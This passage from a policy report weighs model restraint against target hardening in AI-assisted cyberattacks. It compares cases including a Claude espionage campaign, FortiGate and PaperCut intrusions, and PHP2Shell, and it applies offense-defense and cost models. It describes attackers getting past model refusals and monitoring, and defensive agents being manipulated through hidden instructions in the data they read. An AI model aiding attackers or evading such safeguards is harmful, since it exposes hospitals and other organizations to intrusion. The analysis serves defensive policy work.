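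The researchers and PHP's developers had agreed to keep the flaws secret until 22 October. On 20 October someone posted about them on a public forum, and the developers moved the patch's release up to 21 October. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that the post revealed that the flaws existed but not how they worked.

Some attackers seem to have known about the flaws before they were patched. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon's decoy servers had recorded attempts to exploit them since 17 October, four days before the patch. The details may have leaked, or someone may have found the flaws independently. AI makes independent discovery more likely, but the timing alone doesn't prove that these attackers used it.

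Greig (2026) reports in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* that, two days after the patch for the PHP bug, dozens of experts said no attempt to exploit it had worked and most published exploits needed ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Sophos had announced a successful attack but then retracted the claim.

GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counts 209,276 attempts on its decoys and two successes, both from one address. The first success came on 28 October, a week after the patch. These counts don't give a reliable success rate for real websites, because decoys differ from real sites and some can't be exploited at all. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), for example, notes that its simple decoys could record attempts but not whether an exploit would have worked.

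On the same day, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls after using the exploits on targets in four countries.

At first, the damage seems to have been limited mainly because the flaws were difficult to exploit. That gave organizations time to patch, and some took their websites offline until they could. But many servers ran old versions of PHP. One count cited by The Hacker News found about 884,000 internet-facing machines reporting version 8.1 or older, which the developers no longer supported. OffSeq lists source code fixes for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, but people running versions older than 7.4 had to upgrade or find other protection.

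Several organizations that described the danger stood to gain from attention to it. Calif was working in an OpenAI program that uses AI to find and fix flaws, and Amazon, GreyNoise and OffSeq sell security services. PHP's developers blamed Calif and another company for revealing too much too early, but they also had to explain why they hadn't fixed a flaw they had known about for two years.

### The cases side by side

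| Case | Attacker's model | Did model restraint help? | Way in | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude espionage | Closed | Refusals failed; bans came after some break-ins | Software flaws, stolen passwords | Bans and warnings; perhaps the model's mistakes |
| FortiGate | Commercial services | No interruption reported | Open management pages, weak passwords, no second factor | Patched services and closed ports |
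| Hugging Face | Closed | No; it hindered the responders | A test that could reach real systems | Logs helped the investigation |
| PaperCut | DeepSeek | OpenAI's safeguards didn't apply | Unpatched servers open to the internet | Unclear |
| Storm-0940 | Unclear | Unclear | A supplier's trusted applications | ConnectWise took services offline |
| PHP2Shell | AI use unproven | Unclear | Newly found flaws | Difficult exploits, then patches |

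There is no evidence that a refusal stopped the attacker in any of these cases. But only the Claude and FortiGate campaigns clearly involved outsiders using models that a provider could monitor. In the PaperCut campaign the attacker may have avoided monitoring, and at Hugging Face the developer ran the agents. Two campaigns are too few to estimate how often refusals work. Both took place before Anthropic introduced its stronger safeguards for Fable 5, so they provide little evidence of how those safeguards would have performed.

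Attackers mostly got in through weak passwords, exposed management pages, unpatched servers or a supplier's access, all of which they could have used without AI. AI let them try these weaknesses on more organizations in less time. The PHP flaws are the clearest exception. AI helped turn a problem that people had dismissed into a working exploit, but it did so for researchers who were trying to get the flaws fixed.

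### What worked and what might have worked

The strongest evidence is for patching and closed ports, because the FortiGate attacker tried to get past them, failed, and recorded the failure. Anthropic's monitoring led to bans and warnings during an active campaign, but how much further damage this prevented is unknown.

ConnectWise's shutdown almost certainly closed one route into its customers' systems, because an application that is offline and disconnected can't log in. The evidence that its isolated backups held against an attack is weaker. ConnectWise found no sign of tampering, but this doesn't show that Storm-0940 tried to tamper with them and failed.

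Investigators also recommend controls that the victims didn't have, some more convincingly than others. Multi-factor authentication would very probably have stopped the FortiGate attacker's usual way in, which required only a password. Taking the management pages off the internet would have stopped it too. The same reasoning supports PaperCut's advice that customers restrict access to their servers from the public internet. For the hospital in the ransomware example, moving the print server behind the staff login gateway would be an easy precaution.

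The effect of segmentation is harder to judge. AWS recommends it, and it might have slowed the FortiGate attacker after the initial break-in. But the attacker had stolen the firewalls' configurations and sometimes administrators' passwords, and might have been able to use connections that the segmentation allowed. Investigators would need to compare similar victims with and without segmentation to see how much it helped.

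PaperCut customers could have protected themselves from the August campaign by installing the fix within days, unless someone else had already breached them. Storm-0940's victims had fewer options. They could have given ConnectWise's applications fewer permissions or watched for unexpected changes to the applications' credentials, but a backup service needs broad access to work. They would still have depended on ConnectWise to protect its own systems.

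### Why the record is skewed

Attacks that a defense prevents rarely become published cases. Suppose 1,000 criminals ask a closed model for help, and refusals make 900 of them give up. The other 100 get past the refusals and attack someone, and investigators publish accounts of 20 of those attacks. Refusals would have failed in all 20 published cases, even though they stopped 90% of the criminals.

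Successful hardening can also go unrecorded. An organization that requires a hardware key may never notice that someone tried a stolen password, and it has little reason to publish a report if it does. The FortiGate notes are valuable because they include failures as well as successes. Developers could provide similar evidence about restraint by publishing whether users gave up, rephrased the request or returned with another account after a model refused. They still couldn't see whether a user had gone to a competitor.

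Anthropic acknowledges this limit in the espionage case, where it could see only how the group used Claude. It thinks the same patterns probably occur with other leading models, which is plausible, but it can't confirm this from its own data. Nobody can monitor a model running on an attacker's own machine in the same way. The published cases therefore probably underrepresent attacks that used open-weight models and overrepresent those that used models whose developers look for misuse and report it.

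The recorded cases probably also include too many careless attackers. Much of what investigators know about the FortiGate and PaperCut campaigns comes from files the attackers left on publicly accessible servers. A more careful criminal with the same models would have left much less evidence and might also have been better at getting past hardened systems.

AI involvement can also be hard to establish. In the FortiGate case, AWS found attack plans written by AI, but it also identified some tools as AI-assisted from their style, such as comments that just repeated function names. A hurried programmer can write such comments too, and newer models often don't. Speed is also an imperfect sign, because ordinary software could try thousands of passwords a minute long before AI agents existed. For Storm-0940, the identification of ARTEX is much better evidence of AI involvement than the 2,900 sign-in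 attempts a minute.

Several articles about the same attack may also depend on a single investigation. Coker and IntelFusions both rely on Microsoft for the details of Storm-0940's campaign, and Markovic relies on GreyNoise for the PaperCut attack. Hunt.io's work is more useful as a check because its researchers examined the PaperCut attacker's files themselves, although they found the server through GreyNoise's report.

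The headline numbers can't be ranked either, because they count different things. The FortiGate figure counts devices, the PaperCut figures count servers and organizations, the Storm-0940 figure counts tenants the group tried to enter, and the PHP2Shell figure of 209,276 counts attempts on decoys. Even within the PaperCut case, Hunt.io found 2,165 logged attempts and only five confirmed sessions in which the attacker had interactive control of a machine, while GreyNoise counted 440 compromised servers.

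A better study would follow a list of targets and compare those the attacker entered with those it didn't. The PaperCut attacker's files contained the start of such a list, 1,005 machines identified as possible targets. If investigators could learn which machines had the patch, which were behind a gateway and which the agents attacked, they could estimate how much each control had helped. National cybersecurity teams are in the best position to ask, because they have the victim data that Hunt.io recovered and are notifying the affected organizations.

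## Does more capable AI favor attackers or defenders?

Attackers used AI to break into PaperCut servers, and Mozilla used it to repair Firefox, so a list of attacks can't show which side gains more from better models. Researchers discuss this question as the offense-defense balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with defend, given each side's skill and spending.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews the literature and finds that scholars appear to lean toward the view that attackers have the advantage online, but haven't reached a consensus. The paper sets that dispute aside and examines whether AI will shift the current balance, which is also the more useful question for choosing between restraining models and hardening targets.

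### Why the balance isn't one number

Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that nobody can assess the balance between offense and defense for cyberspace as a whole. She defines the balance by comparing what attackers gain from an operation, minus its costs, with what defenders gain from stopping it, minus the costs of doing so. These gains and costs depend on who is attacking whom, and why.

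Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment. The attackers had to know how Iranian engineers ran their centrifuges. That knowledge generally isn't stored on computers, so they needed expensive and risky human espionage. She concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it set the nuclear program back by less than three months. But both sides valued the program at much more than they spent, so a high cost won't necessarily deter a determined attacker.

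For the hospital in the ransomware example, the balance between attack and defense depends on the attacker. A ransomware gang can choose any hospital with a security gap. A spy who wants one politician's medical records has to get into the hospital that holds them. Someone who wants to change the dose from a radiotherapy machine without anyone noticing also has to understand the machine and the staff's routine checks. AI probably helps the gang most, because it lets them try hundreds of hospitals with little effort.

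Skilled labor was the largest cost of Stuxnet for both sides. AI now makes much of that labor cheaper for both attackers and defenders, so other constraints matter more. A saboteur may still need an insider, and a hospital still needs permission to restart a computer that doctors are using. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that there is no single answer because attackers and defenders have too many different goals and ways to reach them.

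### More effort on both sides can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both put in more effort. They compare the problem to building a wall along a border. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half the border, but doubling its length may keep the attacker out. Defenders can therefore gain a great deal by closing the remaining gaps, even if the attacker's spending also doubles.

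Their model of cyberattacks counts zero-days, which here are flaws that an attacker has found and the defenders haven't. Suppose a system contains N flaws. The attacker makes enough effort to find A of them and the defenders make enough to find D, with both sides searching at random. The expected number of zero-days is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which can't exceed N. The rest is the share that the defenders have missed. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

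| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero-days | Flaws an attacker must find to expect one zero-day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | Impossible |

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, extra effort by both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once the defenders have found more than half the flaws, extra effort helps them instead, because they already know about most of what the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better search tools as extra effort for both sides, so on this model AI would help attackers at first and defenders once it became good enough.

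The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If they use similar tools and tend to find the same flaws, the defenders do better than the table suggests. Many findings in Anthropic's Glasswing ledger were duplicates, which is some evidence of such overlap, though they all came from one company's searches.

The model also assumes that the number of flaws to find is set at the start, which favors defenders. In practice, a stronger AI model can find flaws that a weaker one would have missed however long it searched. For example, GPT-6 Cyber found dozens of flaws in Firefox after Mozilla had searched it with Mythos Preview. Defenders who have nearly finished searching with one AI model may have to start again with the next.

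A bigger problem is that, in the model, a flaw becomes harmless once a defender finds it. In practice, an attacker can still use the flaw until someone writes a patch and the hospital installs it. Attackers could still use most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by November.

This pattern also doesn't hold for every kind of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defense is probably an exception, because defenders can't surround a ship with a solid wall of interceptors. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile, about one missile in ten gets through. The ship therefore takes more hits as both sides spend more, from about one when each side fires 10 to about ten when each fires 100.

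Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing to future work, but it may resemble the missile case. If the hospital's filters and staff stop 99% of fraudulent messages, a gang that uses AI to send 10,000 messages instead of 100 gets 100 through instead of one. Checking messages faster doesn't solve this. Hardware keys help much more, because they work even when the message is convincing.

### What if new flaws keep arriving?

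Programmers keep adding flaws, so defenders may never reach the bottom row of the table. A second simple model accounts for this. Suppose that each month programmers add b new flaws and defenders remove a fraction a of the existing stock. The stock stops changing at b/a flaws, when removals equal additions.

As a hypothetical example, suppose programmers add 100 flaws a month and defenders fix 5% of existing flaws each month. The total settles at 100/0.05, or 2,000. Suppose AI then doubles new flaws to 200 a month because people write much more code with it. If AI also lets defenders fix 15% a month, the total eventually falls by a third, to about 1,333. If they still fix only 5%, it eventually doubles to 4,000.

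| Months after the change | Defenders remove 15% a month | Defenders still remove 5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 6 | 1,585 | 2,530 |
| 12 | 1,428 | 2,919 |
| Eventually | 1,333 | 4,000 |

If patching stopped, the stock of flaws would grow by 200 every month without limit. In general, the stock shrinks only if AI speeds up the removal of flaws by a larger factor than it speeds up their creation.

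A shrinking stock of flaws can still become more dangerous for a while, because attackers also get better at searching. Suppose attackers could find and use 1% of the original 2,000 flaws, or 20. If AI lets them use 5%, they have about 67 even after the stock has fallen to 1,333. Defenders would have to cut the stock to 400 to get back to 20. That reduction takes months, while attackers benefit from a new model as soon as they can run it.

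Nobody has good figures for a or b across all software. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-written code often includes bugs, which can introduce vulnerabilities, so b may well be rising. Verizon found that organizations fully fixed a smaller share of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 than the year before, which suggests that a was falling before Mythos-class models appeared. Averages also hide large differences between products. A browser that updates itself might get fixes for most of its known flaws within weeks, while a medical scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business gets no fixes.

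### Does an attacker really need only one way in?

A common argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one working exploit, while defenders have to stop every attempt. Balassone and colleagues list this among the standard claims they wanted to test. It is largely true of getting into a network, and AI adds to the advantage by letting attackers check far more possible entrances.

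After breaking in, the intruder also has to avoid mistakes. If the hospital has an independent 30% chance of noticing each of five further steps, the intruder finishes unnoticed only 17% of the time. The PaperCut attacker gained full administrator control at very few of the organizations it breached, although nobody knows how many of the others stopped the attack themselves. The defender's advantage here depends on someone watching and having enough time to respond.

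*Deception and Detection*, an article in the journal *International Security*, argues that defenders have more to gain from automation than attackers do, because attacking requires creative deception. Irregular's tests offer some support, since GPT-6 Astra did much worse at evasion than at attacking networks. But attackers don't always need much creativity. Storm-0940, for example, logged in through applications that customers had already approved.

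### Who benefits from owning the code?

Software makers can examine their whole program before anyone else sees it. Slayton points out that a defender has complete access to its own system, while an attacker has a more limited set of ways in. A company can run its best model on unreleased code every night and fix what it finds, so fewer new flaws reach customers. Bengio and colleagues add that a model's success on tests where it reads source code doesn't reliably carry over to systems whose code it can't see.

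The advantage of having the source code is getting smaller, however. Mythos Preview could exploit the Windows kernel without its source code, and anyone can read open-source programs. The advantage also belongs to the software maker rather than the customer. A hospital owns almost none of the code it runs, so it benefits only if its suppliers search their code for vulnerabilities.

### Why mistakes cost defenders more

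A failed exploit usually wastes a little of the attacker's computing time, while a failed repair can shut down a hospital. *One does not simply defend agentically*, a September 2026 NCSC post by Dave Chismon, one of the British agency's chief technology officers, argues that defenders therefore can't use AI the way attackers do. Martin (2026) explains Chismon's two reasons in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's software gets a clear signal when an exploit works, but a defender often can't tell whether a change has made the network safer. And because defenders work on live systems, someone has to approve each action and answer for the consequences.

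This argument is strong for live systems, and it is why the NCSC wants organizations to judge an automated action by how much it affects, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and whether they can undo it. The agency suggests starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarize threat reports for human analysts.

Before anyone uses a piece of software, its maker can let an AI agent attack a test copy thousands of times, and a crash gives the defender the same clear signal that it would give an attacker. For this reason, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, recommend training offensive agents in closed test networks and using what they learn to build agents that only defend.

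People still have to check the results. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that a model can write a plausible but false bug report in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to review it. An attacker can also submit a patch that secretly adds a vulnerability. The paper cites research in which such attacks cost about a thousand times less than defending against them, and in which automated defenses detected only about 62% of them. The British government had a milder version of this problem when it tested AI for finding flaws in its departments' public code. Its account of the trial, *When AI leaves the lab*, says that setting priorities, reviewing findings and producing patches have to be coordinated so that they don't overwhelm the people involved.

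Hospitals and power companies have another reason to adopt AI tools more slowly than criminals, who can download a new tool and try it the same evening. Bengio and colleagues note that AI security tools are hard to adopt where reliability is essential, because there are no standard ways to check their quality.

### Can defenders afford to search everything?

Large software companies and governments have far more computing power than a criminal gang, which should help defenders. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that this may not be enough. The most capable models take a lot of computation to run, so defenders may be unable to afford to run them on everything an attacker could reach, while the attacker can pay to search one promising part.

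Whether this is right depends on how many organizations share the cost of searching. Suppose a program has 1,000 components and a thorough search of each costs $2,000. The maker would pay $2 million to search them all, while an attacker could search ten for $20,000. But if 50,000 organizations use the program, the maker's search costs $40 per organization. If a contractor wrote the program for a single hospital, that hospital would have to pay the whole cost.

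Zhuo and colleagues expect attackers to target these less common systems. Building an exploit takes a lot of work no matter how many victims it reaches, so attackers have concentrated on widely used software. If AI greatly reduces that work, obscure programs will no longer be too much trouble to attack. The computing advantage is therefore real for Windows and Firefox but may be missing for the custom software that smaller organizations depend on.

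### Systems that nobody can patch

Old equipment is the clearest case of a lasting attacker advantage. If a hospital's scanner no longer gets updates, better tools for finding flaws only add to what attackers know about it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites research on "trailing-edge" organizations, which have little money and rely on old systems. They face attackers with AI, but they can't use AI defenses themselves.

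Replacing equipment also removes flaws, but slowly. If machines last ten years on average, replacement removes less than 1% of the old machines each month. NCSC's *Cyber chief*, published in November 2026, blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations with longstanding weaknesses that AI can find and exploit. Its headline warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, much sooner than most organizations could replace their old machines.

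### Breaking in is not the same as making money

A criminal who has broken in still has to turn the access into money. An attack is worth trying if

p × (V − m) > c

where p is the chance of success, V is what the victim would pay, m is the cost of collecting it, and c is the cost of each attempt. Suppose a victim would pay $20,000 and collecting the ransom costs $5,000 in negotiation and money laundering. If each attempt costs $1,000, the gang needs to succeed about once in 15 attempts. If AI cuts the cost to $10, once in 1,500 is enough. These figures are also only illustrative, but they show why Zhuo and colleagues think that unreliable AI agents can still be profitable.

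Attacking a victim who would pay only $4,000 remains unprofitable however cheap the attempts become, because collecting the money costs more than that. This protects some small organizations for now, but Zhuo and colleagues expect the protection to weaken, since an AI agent could read a victim's documents, work out what is most valuable and tailor the demand without hours of human work. Laundering the money may be harder to automate.

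### Is this the transition or the long run?

Several organizations expect AI to help attackers first and defenders later. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies wrote in June that AI would help improve defense over time but was already making threats faster, larger and more sophisticated. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts short-term opportunities for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* suggests that defensive AI might eventually restore the balance, but warns that attackers can manipulate defensive agents, for example by hiding instructions in data the agents read.

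This evidence fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's model but doesn't prove that defenders will eventually gain the advantage. They call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, since attackers and defenders with similar tools may find the same flaws. They expect a decisive defender advantage only if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

Current data are difficult to interpret. Bengio and colleagues collected security companies' reports of increases for 2024 and 2025: 87% in ransomware and other destructive attacks, 23% in attempts to steal login details, and 92.7% in the amount of data taken by ten major ransomware families. They judged that AI played a limited part and that other causes probably mattered more. Better detection can also make attacks appear more common.

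Martin reported that by September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had yet observed a comparable increase in attacks. This is encouraging but early evidence. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only a few weeks, and the Storm-0940 campaign and the October wave of disclosures came later.

More disclosed flaws could mean that defenders are clearing existing flaws or that programmers are adding new ones faster. Financial losses would be a better measure of harm, but victims often keep them private, and an attack can take months to discover. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the possible changes in the balance between attackers and defenders as significant and difficult to measure.

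Some other measures could distinguish the transition from a lasting defender advantage:

| Measure | During the transition | If defenders are pulling ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws found per dollar in a well-studied program | Steady or rising | Falling, even with stronger models |
| Age of newly found flaws | Mostly years old | Mostly recent |
| Reported flaws without a patch | Increasing | Decreasing |
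| Attacks using flaws the maker didn't know about | Increasing | Decreasing |
| Losses at organizations with old systems | Increasing | Decreasing |

Researchers could also estimate how many flaws remain by comparing two independent searches, much as biologists estimate a fish population by tagging some fish and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws in a program, another finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's flaws. If its 80 flaws are also 40% of all the flaws in the program, the total is about 200, and about 60 are still undiscovered. But teams using similar models would tend to find the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low.

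The available evidence points to the transition. Among the flaws Anthropic has reported, the number without a known patch tripled between May and November, and new models were still finding many flaws in Firefox, one of the most carefully studied programs in the world. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that after two models defeated AISI's hardest test network, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organizations to expose less to the internet.

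Each more capable model could also prolong the transition by revealing flaws that earlier models missed. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) quotes the agencies' warning that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months. Defenders would get out of this cycle sooner if they wrote software with fewer flaws.

### What the answer means for restraint

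If defenders will eventually have the advantage, a temporary delay can be very valuable, because it helps them get through the most dangerous period before attackers catch up. In the 100-flaw example, attackers have 25 zero-days when each side has found 50 flaws. If restraint gives defenders time to find 80 before attackers find 50, the number falls to 10. But if organizations have installed fixes for only 40 of those 80, attackers can still use 30 flaws, including 20 that defenders already know about. A delay therefore makes hardening more urgent, because the delay's value depends on how much hardening organizations do in that time.

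If attackers will keep the advantage, waiting will never make it safe to release a strong model. That strengthens the case for developers to withhold the most dangerous capabilities indefinitely or give them only to vetted users. But this works only if every developer that can build a comparable model does the same. Open-weight models are only months behind, so one company's restraint would delay attackers only briefly. Governments could try to limit open-weight releases, but they would need cooperation from China, where developers make the strongest open-weight models.

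If restraint can't last, a permanent attacker advantage is also a reason to harden targets, but in a different way. Finding and patching flaws would never be enough, so organizations would need to take more systems off the internet, keep less data, and be able to work without their computers while they recover from an attack.

The answer will probably differ between targets for years. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that the benefits of defensive AI go to those who can get, pay for and operate the best systems. A browser maker might gain the long-run defensive advantage while a hospital is still waiting for money to replace its scanner. A developer that releases a model once the browser is safe would be releasing it too early for the hospital, which attackers could target instead.

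## How should money and effort be divided?

Withholding a model until a hospital has strengthened its defenses would protect the hospital, and so would paying to help it strengthen them sooner. To choose between these options, a government or company needs to know how many attacks the next million dollars would prevent if spent on each.

### A way to compare the two

Let r be the share of successful attacks that would depend on the models developers restrain, s the share of those that restraint blocks, and d the share of blocked attackers who switch to another model and succeed anyway. Restraint then removes this share of successful attacks:

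r × s × (1 − d)

If hardening cuts the attackers' success rate by a share h, it removes h. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | r | s | d | Successful attacks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers have good alternatives | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 12% |
| Attackers have few alternatives | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 65% |

To match restraint, a hardening program would have to cut the success rate by 12% in the first row and by almost two-thirds in the second. The safeguards are equally good in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from what else attackers can use, which one developer can't control. Raising s from 0.8 to 0.9 would remove another 8.1% of attacks in the second row but only 1.5% in the first.

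Hardening loses some of its effect in a similar way, because a gang that fails at one hospital may break into another. Suppose a measure reaches organizations that receive a share c of all attacks, stops a share e of the attacks that would have succeeded there, and a share m of the stopped attackers find another victim. Then

h = c × e × (1 − m)

If hardware keys went to organizations that receive half of all attacks, stopped 60% of those attacks, and a third of the stopped attackers succeeded elsewhere, h would be 20%. Equipping every hospital in a region would raise c and probably lower m, because attackers would find fewer easy victims nearby.

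Nobody has measured any of these quantities well. Published attacks are too skewed a sample to estimate r from. Developers' tests count blocked requests, but a gang can often rephrase a blocked request and continue its attack, so the tests don't measure s, which counts blocked attacks. The FortiGate attacker's notes show that patches and closed ports stopped some attacks, but they don't show what share, so they can't be used to estimate h.

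The variable d is the hardest to measure because a developer can't see where a blocked user goes. Aspen Digital, a policy program of the Aspen Institute, reports that Niels Provos replicated some of Mythos's findings using weaker commercial models and a good harness (the software that connects a model to tools and memory). If criminals can do the same, d is high for finding flaws.

r and d also depend on the kind of attack. Almost any model can write a phishing message, so blocking one model achieves little. A working attack on Chrome is harder to produce, and Epoch's researchers spent heavily trying to make one with GLM-5.3 and failed. Restraint therefore helps most when developers apply it to rare abilities, and it helps less once an open-weight model has the same ability.

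The formula also leaves out the harm restraint does to defenders. In the first row, 88% of successful attacks remain, so the gain would disappear if losing AI tools weakened defenders enough for attackers to succeed 14% more often. In the second row, attackers would have to succeed almost three times as often to erase the gain.

In June, a US order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. According to SANS, a security training organization, 76 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and SANS agrees that the controls probably hurt defenders more than attackers. That is plausible because the order cut off every customer, but the argument is weaker against a classifier that blocks exploit requests and still allows patching.

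### What each measure costs

| Measure | Main costs | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers and monitoring | Engineers, reviewers, computing, blocked honest work | Developers and their users |
| Withholding a model | Lost sales, delayed benefits | Developers and would-be users |
| Verified access | Vetting, waiting for approval | Developers and defenders |
| Patching | Writing and testing fixes, downtime | Software makers, volunteers and customers |
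| Hardware keys | The keys, help-desk time | Each organization |
| Segmentation | Network engineers, equipment | Each organization |
| Detection | Software, staff at all hours | Each organization |

Some hardening is much cheaper than the rest. As a rough illustration, a hospital with 2,000 employees could buy each of them two security keys at $30 apiece for $120,000. Keeping one person on duty at all hours to watch alerts would take about five people, since a week has 168 hours and each person works 40, less holidays and sick leave. At $120,000 each, they would cost $600,000 every year. Ten hospitals could share the team for $60,000 a year each, if one person on duty could handle all their alerts.

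A strategy can be worth its total cost even when spending more on it is not worthwhile. Suppose attacks would cost a sector $1 billion a year without any restraints on models. In the first row of the earlier table, safeguards save $120 million of that. Raising s from 0.8 to 0.9 saves another $15 million, so if the improvement costs $30 million a year, it costs more than it saves. Hardening that cost the same and cut the remaining $880 million by 4% would save about $35 million.

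### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the most direct argument for spending on hardening. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things".

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A fraudulent email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the attacker doesn't have to show it to the model. To refuse every request for such an email, the model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. They would therefore put most defenses where the attack arrives, using tools such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

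This argument is strong for phishing and for attackers who split their work into harmless-looking requests. It is weaker when the model carries out the attack itself. The FortiGate attacker, for example, had to give a model a victim's network layout and passwords to get its advice, which a classifier could also have read.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some protections belong in the model and others in the systems around it, and that "blanket statements" either way don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think developers should train models to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They also see an advantage in closed models, because a developer can look back over hundreds of an account's requests instead of judging each one as it arrives. Their objection therefore applies much more to refusals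 than to monitoring and bans.

Their 2024 conclusion that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection is out of date. GLM-5.3 has since built working attacks on six consecutive versions of Firefox.

### Wide access with monitoring

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Joshua Saxe (2026), who has had a long career in cybersecurity, proposes to "let defenders use the best tools and give them an unfair advantage." He wants developers to offer their strongest closed models widely, monitor them for abuse and respond quickly.

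He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. Skilled attackers could break into almost any organization before AI, so he thinks they have less to gain from it. He also expects attackers to avoid closed models, where dedicated teams can detect and block them.

Monitoring and blocking abusers are also forms of restraint, so Saxe objects mainly to refusals and limited access. If he is right that attackers avoid closed models, r is small and those measures achieve little. But the espionage group used Claude, and the FortiGate attacker used commercial AI services for over five weeks. The FortiGate attacker also had only low to medium skills, which weakens an argument based on what skilled teams could already do.

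Saxe's essay *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* compares AI models with older security tools that critics also feared, such as Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits. Saxe says defenders benefited more than attackers from each of those tools. The comparison is limited, because a model can also write new exploits. He also argues that if attackers had been short of new flaws, AI would already have caused a surge in breaches. He wrote this before the PaperCut and Storm-0940 campaigns. Those attackers reached many organizations quickly, but mostly through familiar kinds of weaknesses, which partly supports his argument. He says he would support locking down a model if the evidence ever justified it.

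His list of what to fix first is more convincing than his forecast. It includes exposed administration pages, missing multi-factor authentication, outdated software, accounts with too many permissions, unsegmented networks and broken logging. Attackers exploited several of these weaknesses in the recorded cases, and fixing them helps whatever the values of r and d.

### Staged release

Anthropic and OpenAI both favor giving strong models to trusted defenders first and to others later. Anthropic says it aims to give "Mythos-level defense" to as many defenders as it safely can, and to broaden access as its safeguards improve. OpenAI's rule, in its cybersecurity action plan, is "the more powerful or permissive the capability, the stronger the vetting".

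This approach makes most sense when attackers have few alternatives. That was true for building complex exploits when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but by September anyone could download GLM-5.3. Staged release is therefore justified mainly by the few months' head start it gives defenders. If a developer keeps blocking a task after open-weight models can do it well, the block still hinders defenders but does much less to hinder attackers. Both companies sell the models they are restricting, so outsiders should help decide when a restriction has stopped being useful.

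Some critics reject the approach more broadly. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the current restrictions "excessive and likely counterproductive to security goals in the long run". Brian Williamson, a consultant to technology companies and governments, writes for CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, that restrictions may at best delay determined hackers and at worst put defenders at a disadvantage. But staged release is meant to delay attackers, and Williamson doesn't estimate how much that delay is worth.

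### Limits on open-weight models

If governments could keep strong open-weight models away from attackers, r would rise and d would fall. The idea is attractive because this could move the world from the first row of the earlier table towards the second.

According to Aspen Digital, the US administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models in mid-July. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability. Developers can't do this to a copy on somebody else's computer, so the bill would be hard to reconcile with releasing weights. The Frontier Act, a similar bill introduced the same day, would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that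 poses an imminent, catastrophic risk.

The main objection to restricting models is that the restrictions would be hard to enforce. Saxe writes that "stopping capability diffusion just clearly won't work", because it would take the kind of cooperation between the United States and China that has failed on Taiwan, Iran and climate change. Williamson expects export restrictions to fail for software that anyone can copy. A national ban would mostly affect people who obey the law, so a ransomware gang would keep its copy of GLM-5.3, while a company in Hugging Face's position would lose the model it needed to investigate an attack.

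Saxe thinks American developers should release stronger open-weight models. Otherwise, he fears, organizations in democracies will let models under the Chinese government's indirect control run commands on their servers. He accepts that stronger open-weight releases would give attackers more capability but considers the other danger far greater. He estimates neither risk, and the two are hard to compare because a hidden weakness in a model might never show up, while ransomware attacks happen every day.

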